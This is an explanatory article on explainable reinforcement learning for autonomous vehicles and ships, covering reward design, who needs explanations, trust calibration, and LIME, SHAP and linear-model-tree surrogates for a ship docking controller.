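# Explainable reinforcement learning in autonomous vehicles and ships: what explanations are for and how they are judged

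## What is a learned controller, and why is it hard to explain?

Research on explainable reinforcement learning tries to make the behaviour of trained controllers understandable to people. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. A program acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts itself to raise its total score over time. The method has produced programs that play Go, move robots, steer cars and dock ships. The trained controller is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numbers are set by training rather than by hand, and it contains no written reasons for its actions that a person could look up.

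Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace much of the interest in the subject to an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme began with simpler kinds of machine learning and later included RL. They want controllers to be explainable because, without some grasp of how a controller works, a person can hardly tell when to intervene or whether to trust it.

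### One vehicle as an example

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cruise controller on traffic recorded on the I-24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. The controller, which does not steer, is designed to damp stop-and-go waves, the jams that travel backwards through dense traffic as each driver brakes and speeds up again, because smoother traffic burns less fuel.

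The *state*, $s_t$, is the situation at time $t$. The controller receives only part of it, called an observation. This includes the car's speed now and over the last half second, the speed of the car in front, the gap between them, and two limits on that gap. It also includes target speeds, computed from traffic data, for the car's present position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. The *action*, $a_t$, is an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared.

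The *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the learned rule that determines how likely each action $a$ is in situation $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. This network is tiny by current standards, with four hidden layers of 64 units, but the connections between those layers alone account for 12,288 of these numbers.

Training needs a *reward*, the score for each step. Lightly simplified, the one for this car is

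$$r_t = -0.06\,\bar{E}_t \;-\; 0.02\,a_t^2 \;-\; 0.6\,[\text{gap outside its limits}] \;-\; 0.005\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}_t$ is the average rate of fuel use of the car and the 24 cars behind it, the bracket equals 1 when the gap is too small or too large and 0 otherwise, and $h_t/v_t$ is the gap in seconds (distance divided by the car's speed). The controller scores higher when fuel use is low and the car drives smoothly, keeps a sensible distance, and hangs back no more than necessary. Braking at the limit subtracts 0.18 points in the second term, while a gap outside the limits subtracts 0.6.

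A controller that chased each step's reward separately would drive badly, so training maximises the *discounted return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Lichtlé and colleagues used 0.999, with one decision per second and practice runs of 50 seconds, so a reward at the end of a run still counts for about 95% of an immediate one. With a factor of 0.9 it would count for about half a percent, and training would barely reward the car for slowing early for a jam.

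The last piece is the *action-value function*:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_t = a,\; \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reads it as the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Suppose traffic is crawling half a kilometre ahead. Holding speed may score better than easing off for the next five seconds and worse over the next forty, and $Q$ adds all of that up into one figure per option. Some methods learn $Q$ directly. Q-learning, for instance, repeatedly nudges its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

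$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ the size of the nudge. The controller then picks whichever action has the highest $Q$.

A $Q$ function is useful for explanation because it estimates the return from each option, including those the controller passed over. But not every learned controller has one. Lichtlé and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly with help from a second network, which estimates the expected return from each state. They also gave that second network information that exists only in the simulator, such as an identifier for the stretch of recorded traffic being replayed. A car would carry only the policy, which takes in an observation and outputs an acceleration. Any account of the expected return would have to come from an additional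 model.

Two hand-written rules can override the policy. If the time to collision, computed with the car's own speed slightly exaggerated, falls to six seconds, the car brakes at its limit regardless of the network's output. If the gap grows beyond an upper limit (120 m or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer), the car accelerates. Hard braking may therefore come from a rule rather than the learned policy, and even a perfect explanation of the network would then miss the cause.

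### Why a classifier is easier

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Milani and colleagues point out that many explanation techniques treat a policy as a classifier, with the state as the input and the action as the label. These techniques explain the action at each instant but leave out a lot.

A learned controller may not have a list of labels to choose from. People ask why a car slowed down instead of keeping its speed, not why it decelerated at 1.2 rather than 1.1 metres per second squared, so someone has to divide the continuous range into actions a person would name before the question can be answered. Most vehicles also have several controls that work together. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated racing car whose controller sets accelerator, brake, clutch, gear and steering at the same moment.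 A controller that docks a ship has to balance several thrusters, and the push of one makes sense only given the push of the others. Explaining each output separately can produce true statements that don't explain why the vehicle acted as it did.

The reasons for an action also lie in its later effects, sometimes on things the controller cannot observe. The Nashville controller opens a gap now so that the cars behind it can avoid braking later. The reward that shaped the network during training includes those cars' fuel use, but the network's inputs cover only the car itself and the road ahead. A feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an action, therefore cannot show that the car slowed to help the cars behind it.

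RL controllers are also hard to explain because their actions can't be checked against correct answers. When a classifier labels a cyclist as a mailbox, everyone agrees that it made a mistake, and the explanation can start there. An RL controller is trained only to maximise a reward, which is itself a proxy for what its designers want. Lichtlé and colleagues, for example, wanted to cut the fuel use of traffic as a whole, but they found that infrequent rewards are harder to learn from, so they used quantities they could compute at every step. If the resulting car behaves oddly, the training may have failed, the reward may favour the odd behaviour, or the behaviour may be a good strategy that the observer doesn't yet understand.

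A learned controller is also hard to explain because a manoeuvre is rarely one decision. Slowing for a jam over half a minute takes about thirty decisions at the rate used in training. Each is minor, and it is not obvious which one should count as "the decision to slow down". Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions, or the whole policy. Milani and colleagues add explanations that trace behaviour to the training experiences or parts of the reward that produced it.

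### Interpretability, transparency and explanation

Researchers acknowledge that the field's vocabulary is inconsistent. Puiutta and Veith found no agreed meaning for "interpretability". Some researchers meant that a model can be presented in understandable terms, others meant that a user can correctly predict its output, and some used "transparency" as a synonym. Under Puiutta and Veith's own proposal, a method must extract the reasons for a model's behaviour and present them in a form that would let a lay person predict that behaviour. Saulières distinguishes methods that provide an explanation from methods that make behaviour transparent by design, but calls both "explanations" for convenience.

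The term "explainable AI" is used even more loosely in shipping. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) treat "automation transparency" as another name for it, though much of what they require is that operators know what the system is doing now and will do next.

A model is interpretable if a person can read the policy itself, perhaps as a short set of rules, and work out what it will do. A display is transparent if it shows what the system perceives, is doing and will do next. An explanation gives a reason for what the system does. For the cruise controller, a screen showing "car ahead 45 m, slowing to 60 km/h" would be transparent even though no one can read the network behind it. The message "Slowing because traffic is crawling 500 m ahead" would be an explanation, though it could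 be false.

Explanations can also be local, covering one decision in one situation, or global, covering the whole policy. A global explanation might be that the car begins to ease off whenever the target speed 500 m ahead drops well below its own. This is no use to someone with six seconds to react. An engineer deciding whether to release the software gets little help from a local explanation, because what held at one moment may not hold at the next.

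### The people and the levels of automation

Who receives the explanation depends on who is left in or near the vehicle. A driver may have to take over. A passenger has no controls, except perhaps a stop button. On a ship's bridge, the officer of the watch is in charge of navigation for a few hours at a time on the master's behalf, and applies the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions. A remote operator does the officer's job from elsewhere, usually a centre on shore. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote control, in which the operator steers the vessel in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator watches and steps in only when needed.

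Two official scales describe how the work is divided. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels for road vehicles. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses four degrees for ships.

| Scale | Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, cars | 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | The driver drives |
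| | 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver does the rest |
| | 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver supervises throughout |
| | 3 | Drives under set conditions | A person takes over on request |
| | 4 | Drives under set conditions and reaches a safe stop unaided | Nobody aboard needs to take over |
| | 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nobody aboard needs to take over |
| IMO, ships | 1 | Automates some processes and supports decisions | Seafarers aboard run the ship |
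| | 2 | Carries out remote commands | An operator elsewhere controls it, with seafarers aboard |
| | 3 | Carries out remote commands | An operator elsewhere controls it, with nobody aboard |
| | 4 | Decides and acts by itself | People on shore monitor and support |

The SAE scale ranks cars by how much of the driving the machine does, but the middle degrees of the IMO scale depend on where the humans are, so a degree-three ship might involve no machine decisions at all. The IMO's umbrella term, maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), is also broad. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* defines it as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". Neither scale measures whether a vehicle uses learning, so a level 4 car or a degree-four ship could run entirely on hand-written code.

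### Where reinforcement learning is in use

RL is now used to train cars that drive on public roads, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the technology. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training its robotaxi software in simulation with rewards and penalties, then using larger "teacher" models to train smaller ones that fit in the car. By August 2026 the fleet had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo also trains on recorded driving, and neither post specifies how much RL contributes, so it is unclear to what degree the software is an RL controller. The company warns against networks that turn camera pixels directly into steering commands, because their decisions are hard to understand. Its remedy is a separate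 onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. This safeguard can reject a plan, but it does not explain why the driving model produced it.

The Chinese supplier Momenta (2026) claimed in March that its R6 was the country's first mass-produced driving model of its kind trained by RL. It sells R6 for assisted driving, which a human supervises. In April Momenta (2026) announced that a successor, R7, had entered mass production and that more than 800,000 cars had Momenta's systems, though it is unclear how many of them run an RL-trained model. Not all learned driving models are trained by trial and error. Tesla's *Article 39* page describes the core of its supervised driving system as a network that imitates good human driving.

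Researchers have also used RL on public roads. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) and Jang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) both describe a November 2022 trial in which a team ran RL-based controllers on 100 cars on the I-24. The fuel savings that Lichtlé and colleagues published for their own controller come from simulation. When it controlled 8 of 200 vehicles, miles per gallon across the whole column rose by about 20% on the most congested recording and by about 4% on one where traffic flowed freely.

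At sea the picture is much thinner. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) includes an RL controller for a simulated version of milliAmpere, an experimental Norwegian ferry. Its remaining failures were mainly collisions with obstacles that appeared right in front of the vessel, which had only a rear thruster and forward motion with which to avoid them. (No inspection of the network would turn up that cause, since it lies in the controls the designers provided.)

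Some work has gone beyond simulation. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control* (2025) concerns field tests, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) deals with a craft that collects floating waste. These are research vehicles, and there seems to be no public evidence that an RL controller steers any merchant ship in regular service. Crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, though a growing number are on trial, according to the IMO in PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*.

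Many experiments on how people respond to explanations from "autonomous" vehicles involve no learned controller. Some use a planner, a program that searches for a good path according to criteria an engineer wrote. Others use a mock-up, such as a video, a scripted simulator drive, or a car that a hidden human steers. Researchers use scripts because they are safe and show every participant the same event. A finding that passengers feel calmer when a car announces its next move probably carries over to an RL-trained car. But in a mock-up, the experimenters can display a correct explanation of why the car braked because they decided that it would, whereas with a learned controller they would first have to find out the reason.

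## Who needs an explanation, and for what?

Suppose a ship with a learned docking controller stops a few metres short of the quay. The developer who trained the controller will want to know why, as will the assessor who must decide whether the ship may carry passengers, the officer on the bridge and a passenger waiting to get off. If the ship then drifts into a moored boat, an accident investigator will also want to know. No single explanation will suit all five.

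In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) studied an RL controller that docks a simulated vessel in a model of Trondheim harbour, Norway. Its designers penalised it heavily for getting close to obstacles. The quay counted as an obstacle, so the controller stayed away from its berth, and the designers had to add a reward for approaching it.

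Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide the uses of explanations into debugging and teaming. In debugging, people check before release that a controller behaves as expected and within the law, or investigate after something has gone wrong. In teaming, people use explanations while the controller is running to coordinate with it, decide how far to trust it or hold it to account. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the division with a small game world of farmers, soldiers and skeletons, but it also applies fairly well to vehicles. Developers, assessors and investigators use explanations for debugging, while the officer on a ship's bridge uses them for teaming. A passenger doesn't fit well in either group because passengers share no task with the controller.

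### Debugging: developers, assessors and investigators

A developer looking for faults before deployment wants to know what caused the behaviour and where else it might occur. They usually have hours or weeks to investigate, and can repeat the same docking in simulation as often as needed. For the ship that stops short, the developer would check the reward if the explanation identified the obstacle penalty as the cause, or the sensors if it identified the measured distance. They can also test the explanation by changing the suspected cause and retraining the controller. If the ship still stops short, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The explanation succeeds if it helps the developer find real faults, ideally more of them or sooner than they would without it.

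An assessor might work for a regulator, a certification body or the company's own safety department. They must judge whether the controller behaves acceptably in all the conditions in which it will be allowed to operate, and may have months to do so. A local explanation of one docking can't show this. The assessor needs to know how often the ship stops short, in which conditions, and what the training left out. The reward for the Trondheim controller took no account of the COLREGs, so nobody should presume that it would give way to another vessel, even if its approach to the quay looks sensible. Whatever the law requires the developer to disclose, an explanation succeeds for the assessor if it leads to a correct decision, which is sometimes to refuse approval. The assessor is therefore more demanding than the developer, who may be hoping for approval.

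An accident investigator wants to know what caused the accident, whether another action would have avoided it and whether it could happen again. Gyevnar and Towers classify this work as debugging because fault investigation is standard engineering practice. The investigator has plenty of time but usually only one event to study. If nobody recorded the controller's inputs and software version, no explanation method can recover them. The investigator also has to establish whether the learned policy acted or a hand-written rule overrode it, as can happen in the Nashville cruise controller. An investigation succeeds if the cause it identifies fits the record and leads to a change that prevents a repeat.

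### Teaming: operators and passengers

An operator wants to know whether the controller is about to do something wrong and whether to take over. The operator may have a few seconds to decide in a car, or minutes on a ship in open water and much less beside a quay. An explanation that arrives after the manoeuvre is too late for the operator, though a developer could still use it. An explanation succeeds if the operator takes over when necessary and otherwise leaves the controller alone.

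Gyevnar and Towers distinguish three forms of teaming. In *oversight*, people observe or instruct the controller. In *support*, the person does the task and the controller assists. In *cooperation*, both act in the same environment. If the software only suggests thruster settings, a ship's officer can consider each suggestion before anything happens. If the software docks the ship under the officer's oversight, the manoeuvre continues unless someone stops it.

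A passenger mostly wants to know whether something is wrong and how long it will last. "Waiting for another boat to leave the berth" is a good explanation if it's true, and it doesn't need to mention thrusters or rewards. An explanation succeeds if the passenger is correctly informed, no more worried than the situation warrants, and aware of anything they need to do. Reassurance alone is a poor measure of success, because a soothing message would also reassure people while the controller was failing. Misplaced confidence does less immediate harm in a passenger than in an officer, but it could still keep someone from pressing a stop button.

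### The developer and the seafarer

Gjærum and colleagues compare two of these people in detail.

| | Developer | Seafarer or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Good analytical skills, perhaps little knowledge of ships | Knows ships, perhaps with weaker analytical skills |
| Risk | Works in simulation, where errors cause no damage | Works with a real vessel, where errors can damage property or injure people |
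| Time | Can study the controller without pressure | Must judge it in real time |
| Tools | Analytical and mathematical tools | None of these |
| Detail | Wants a lot | Wants only what is necessary, because other displays and the view outside also need attention |
| Edge cases | Looks for them in order to expose faults | Wants to stay out of them |
| Response to a fault | Lets the controller carry on and studies it | Intervenes |

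The comparison is plausible, but the researchers drew it up themselves and report no interviews with either group. It also treats seafarers and operators as one user, although a remote operator on shore runs no risk of injury and can't feel the ship move or look out of its windows. The row on edge cases needs some care too, because an officer would rather not experience an edge case but has good reason to want a warning when the ship is getting close to one.

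Gjærum and colleagues then designed a display for each user from the same feature attributions, calculated separately for each of the controller's five outputs: the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the stern, and the force of a third thruster at the bow. The developer gets plots of the attributions, the vessel's state and the controller's actions at every step of a docking, which Gjærum and colleagues consider too slow to read in real time. The seafarer gets a drawing of the vessel with the thruster forces marked on it, next to four scores labelled distance to berthing point, velocity, obstacle and heading.

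To get from the detailed scores to the four, they first ignore the signs and add up each input's scores over all the outputs:

$$I^{F} = \sum_{a} \left| I^{F}_{a} \right|$$

Here $I^{F}_{a}$ is the score of input $F$ for output $a$. The scores of related inputs are then added together, so that forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn all become "velocity". Suppose the distance to an obstacle scores 0.4 for one stern thruster and −0.4 for the other. The absolute values sum to 0.8, so the officer can see that the obstacle mattered a lot but not that it pushed the two outputs in opposite directions. This is probably sensible for someone who has only a few seconds to look, but a developer who suspects that one thruster is responding the wrong way would need the signs that the sum leaves out.

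The simpler display can also mislead. Gjærum and colleagues warn that a high score for velocity means that velocity strongly influenced the controller's choice, not that the ship is moving fast. Nobody had tested either display on its intended users, so it is unclear whether officers would make this distinction under pressure. Such testing is often missing from research on explainable RL. Saulières counted user studies in only 55 of 238 papers.

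A company could record everything once and show each person the relevant part, roughly as the two displays do. This solves the problem of presentation but doesn't supply information that the record lacks. Attribution scores from one docking can't establish how often the ship stops short, which the assessor needs to know, and they don't show the officer its next move. The purposes can also conflict. If the controller enters conditions it handles badly, the officer should become more alert, and a message written to keep passengers calm would work against that. Gyevnar and Towers likewise conclude that an explanation that helps a researcher debug faulty behaviour won't necessarily help an end user calibrate trust, and that trying to meet every criterion at once is counterproductive.

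### Trust and reliance

According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), researchers have mostly assessed how people use AI systems by measuring trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable.

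Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the docking controller switched on, and trust influences it but doesn't determine it. An officer might trust the controller but dock by hand because setting it up takes too long, while a less trusting colleague leaves it running because they have to answer a radio call. Lee and See report that operators lean towards manual control when their confidence in their own skill is high and their trust in the system is low.

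People can rely on a machine too much, which engineers call *misuse*, or too little, which they call *disuse*. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship went off course and ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the possible benefit.

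Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. In *The more you know*, a paper on highly automated driving, Kraus and colleagues (2019) describe the ideal as an exact match with the system's capabilities and actual performance. Matching its average performance isn't enough. A controller might dock successfully 99% of the time in calm weather and 70% of the time in a strong crosswind. An officer who believes it is about 90% reliable in all weathers may be right over a whole season, yet trusts it slightly too little on calm days and far too much on windy ones. The officer's trust is poor in both *specificity*, Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows a particular function or situation, and *resolution*, their term for how finely it reflects differences in capability.

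A good explanation will sometimes lower trust. The simulation used to train the Trondheim controller applied no external forces, such as gusts of wind, to the vessel. An officer who learned this should trust the controller less on a windy day.

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to reliability. Lee and See cite research in which pilots became more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A trust score also does not show how well someone monitors a machine. In one experiment they describe, people with a stronger general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. They advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

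Their title also contains the phrase "appropriate reliance", but they never define it, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out. A common definition, given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is that people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis favour a stricter definition, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who approves everything from a faultless controller meets the common definition without showing this ability, and would also approve the controller's first mistake.

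### A hundred manoeuvres

An invented example shows why these distinctions matter. A controller proposes 100 manoeuvres, 90 right and 10 dangerous, and an operator accepts or rejects each one. The operator accepts 80 right and 4 dangerous manoeuvres without explanations, and 88 right and 8 dangerous ones with them. The last row of the table adds an operator who approves everything without looking.

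| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Dangerous, accepted | Dangerous, rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 80 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 86 |
| With explanations | 88 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| Approves everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Correct decisions rise from 86 to 90, and a questionnaire would very likely show more trust as well. But the operator now scores the same as someone who accepts every proposal without looking, and has become worse at telling good proposals from bad ones. Acceptance of right manoeuvres rose from 89% to 98%, while acceptance of dangerous ones doubled from 40% to 80%, so the gap between the two shrank from 49 percentage points to 18.

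Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the errors cost. Let $c_d$ be the cost of accepting a dangerous manoeuvre and $c_r$ the cost of rejecting a right one. The total cost is

$$4c_d + 10c_r \ \text{ without explanations and } \ 8c_d + 2c_r \ \text{ with them.}$$

Explanations do more harm than good when $c_d$ is more than twice $c_r$. If hitting the quay is 50 times as bad as a needless delay, the total harm is 210 without explanations and 402 with them. But if an operator overrides a correct emergency stop, the override may cause a collision. An explanation that prevents such rejections could be worth having even if it leads operators to accept a few more wrong manoeuvres.

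Experiments on AI advice, none of them with vehicles, have found milder versions of the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations showed no sign of helping people tell right advice from wrong.

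*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) comes closer to the invented case. People relied more on correct advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on input features. But when the advice was wrong, people shown examples were less likely to stick to their own correct judgement than people given no explanation. The estimated drop ranges from 1.0% to 24.6%, so its direction is more certain than its size.

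Other studies have had better results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They classed the effect of the interventions as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six, though not all the interventions were explanations. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about experienced ship's officers. Most also asked people to decide both before and after seeing the advice, which someone supervising a moving vehicle can rarely do.

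Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure actionability, which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. This is a better test than asking people whether they feel they understand. Taken literally, however, the explanations in the invented example pass it, since the operator accepted 12 more manoeuvres than before. The definition should also require the change in behaviour to be correct. For an operator, this requires counting acceptances of right and wrong manoeuvres separately, because more trust can raise both.

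## Can a simpler model stand in for the controller?

Gjærum and colleagues calculated the scores on the two Trondheim displays from a second, simpler model that they had fitted to imitate the docking controller. Researchers call such a model a *surrogate*. An explanation taken from a surrogate describes the surrogate, and it holds for the controller only where the two behave alike.

The controller is a network with nine inputs: the distances to the berth ahead and to the side, the difference between the ship's heading and the heading it needs at the quay, its forward speed, its sideways speed, its rate of turn, the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and a flag that shows whether the ship has hit something. The five outputs are a force between −70 and 100 kilonewtons (kN) and an angle between −90 and 90 degrees for each of the two stern thrusters, and a sideways force of up to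 50 kN in either direction for the bow thruster.

The network has two layers of 400 units between its inputs and outputs, which gives it 165,600 connections. Ella-Lovise Rørvik, who worked with Gjærum, trained it in simulation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Lichtlé and colleagues used for the Nashville cruise controller. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, but limits how far each batch of experience can change the policy. After about six million decisions, the controller could dock from up to 400 metres away.

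### Scoring the inputs to one decision

Suppose the controller has just commanded 45 kN from the bow thruster, and someone wants to know which inputs account for it. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of the current state with small changes to the inputs and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the resulting commands, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real state. If the command rises by about 2 kN for each extra metre of sideways distance, distance gets a coefficient of 2. The formula only has to describe the network's behaviour near this one state, so it may be wrong for a ship elsewhere in the harbour. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so it works with any kind of controller.

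SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the controller's inputs and the winnings are its command. SHAP compares the command with and without each input, and averages the difference over every order in which the inputs could be added. A network can't run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces the missing input with values from other states.

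In an example with only two inputs, distance and speed, the average command is 5 kN when neither is known, 25 kN when only distance is known, 15 kN when only speed is known and 45 kN when both are. Distance raises the command by 20 kN if it is added first and 30 kN if it is added second, so its score is the average, 25 kN. Speed raises it by 10 or 20 kN and scores 15 kN. The two scores add up to 40 kN, the difference between the actual command and the 5 kN starting point. This property makes SHAP attractive, but the method requires a lot of computation. Nine inputs have 512 combinations, and each one requires many runs with different values filled in for the unknown inputs. A common variant, Kernel SHAP, reduces the computation by estimating the scores from a sample of combinations.

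LIME and SHAP both run the network on invented states, some of which could never occur. A ship beside its berth is always close to an obstacle, the quay, but the methods may test a copy of that state in which the nearest obstacle is 100 metres away. The controller never met such a state in training, so its command there reveals little about how it docks, but the explanation still uses that command. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, raise this problem and point out that SHAP assumes the inputs vary independently, which they often don't in robotics. They also cite research in which a deliberately biased model could hide its bias from methods of this kind.

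Researchers have applied both LIME and SHAP to docking controllers. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) compares Kernel SHAP and LIME with the tree method that Gjærum and colleagues use. A master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), applies LIME and SHAP to another PPO controller with nine inputs and five commands. The thesis gives scores for every input and command but concludes that how to use them in practice still needs investigation.

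### A tree of linear formulas

LIME fits a new formula for every state it explains. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods that do this are often too slow for use during a manoeuvre. A *linear model tree* avoids the delay because it is fitted entirely in advance. It divides the possible states into regions and stores linear formulas for each one.

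Reading the tree starts with a question about one input, such as whether the berth is more than 60 metres ahead. The answer leads to another question, perhaps about the nearest obstacle, and so on until the branch ends in a *leaf*. For each thruster command, the leaf holds a formula

$$f_\ell(x) = \sum_F w_F\, x_F + c$$

where $x_F$ is the value of input $F$, $w_F$ is its weight and $c$ is a constant. The trees leave out the collision flag, which matters only during training, so each formula has eight weights and a constant.

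Gjærum and colleagues built their trees in three steps:

1. They ran the controller from 1,000 starting points and recorded each state and the commands that followed. They used 800 of the starting points to build the trees, 50 for validation and 150 for testing.
2. They began with all the building data in one group and tried many ways of dividing it in two by a threshold on a single input. For each division they fitted linear formulas to both halves, and they kept the division with the smallest squared error between the formulas and the controller's commands.
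3. They went on dividing groups until the tree reached its maximum number of leaves, or until no division reduced the error while leaving enough data on both sides.

This procedure is *greedy*, meaning it takes the best division at each step without looking ahead. It can therefore miss an excellent division that only becomes available after a poor one. Finding the best possible tree would take far too long, so Gjærum and colleagues used knowledge of ships instead. They made the procedure consider the position of the berth and the heading first, then obstacles, then speeds, following the logic of a ship's guidance system. This cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds and produced smaller, more accurate trees.

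The score of input $F$ for one command is its share of everything that the inputs contribute:

$$I_F = \frac{w_F\, x_F}{\sum_{f} |w_f\, x_f|}$$

Suppose only three inputs matter to the bow thruster in a certain leaf. The berth is 20 metres to the side and distance has a weight of 0.2, so distance contributes 4 kN. Sideways speed contributes −3 kN and the heading difference 1 kN. Dividing each contribution by the sum of their absolute values, 8 kN, gives scores of 0.5, −0.375 and 0.125. Distance raises the command the most, and speed lowers it.

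The calculation leaves out the constant, so the scores would be the same whatever its value. The three contributions here add up to only 2 kN. If the constant is 30 kN, the thruster pushes with 32 kN, and nearly all of that force comes from a term with no score. Where a leaf contains only a constant, the method gives no explanation.

The scores also leave out the questions on the way to the leaf. A tree might switch to a gentler formula once the berth is within 60 metres. At 59 metres, distance could have no weight in that formula and score zero, even though it is the reason the formula applies. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge the problem but caution against simply adding the path to the explanation, because trees can contain questions that make no difference to the result.

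Another weakness of the formula is that the scores depend on where each scale has its zero. If the developers had measured sideways distance from a line 10 metres off the berth, the 20 metres in the example would become 10. The contribution of distance would fall to 2 kN, and the constant would rise by 2 kN to compensate. The thruster would receive the same command in every state, but the scores would be 0.33, −0.5 and 0.17, and speed would replace distance as the most important input.

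For a docking ship, the berth is a natural zero for position and a standstill is a natural zero for speed. Distance to an obstacle is harder to handle because zero means a collision. Unless the weight changes, the obstacle's contribution shrinks as the ship approaches it, whereas an officer would expect a score labelled "obstacle" to grow. Other attribution methods also need a point of comparison. *Integrated gradients*, which works on the network directly, adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a baseline state to the real one. Someone still has to choose that baseline, though the method makes the choice explicit.

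### How close the trees come

Gjærum and colleagues compared the controller with three trees, one built by the plain greedy method and two built with the inputs in the prescribed order. The figures are the average size of the error in each command.

| Command | Full range | 467 leaves, plain | 100 leaves, ordered | 312 leaves, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force, stern thruster 1 | 170 kN | 11.9 kN | 4.6 kN | 3.6 kN |
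| Force, stern thruster 2 | 170 kN | 9.0 kN | 4.0 kN | 3.3 kN |
| Angle, stern thruster 1 | 180° | 7.9° | 3.4° | 2.5° |
| Angle, stern thruster 2 | 180° | 14.1° | 4.8° | 3.7° |
| Force, bow thruster | 100 kN | 3.8 kN | 1.8 kN | 1.3 kN |

The 312-leaf tree was off by about 1.3 to 2.1% of each command's range, compared with 3.8 to 7.8% for the 467-leaf tree. Even the 100-leaf tree had smaller errors than the 467-leaf tree on every command, so the order of the questions mattered more than their number. The group's first tree, presented at a conference in 2021, had 681 leaves and errors of 7.6 to 9.3%. Those errors aren't strictly comparable because they come from a separate test that stopped each run at step 800 to leave out the easy period after arrival.

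The errors average 2%, but they are uneven. For the force of the first stern thruster, the 312-leaf tree's errors have a standard deviation of 7.8 kN, more than twice their average size, so it must be very close most of the time and occasionally far off. Errors in separate commands can also combine, and their effect depends on thrust. An angle error of 3.7 degrees produces about 3 kN of force in the wrong direction when a thruster is pushing with 50 kN, but is harmless when the thruster is idle. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total force and turning moment on the ship. The tree followed the controller closely, but with sudden jumps where it switched from one leaf to another.

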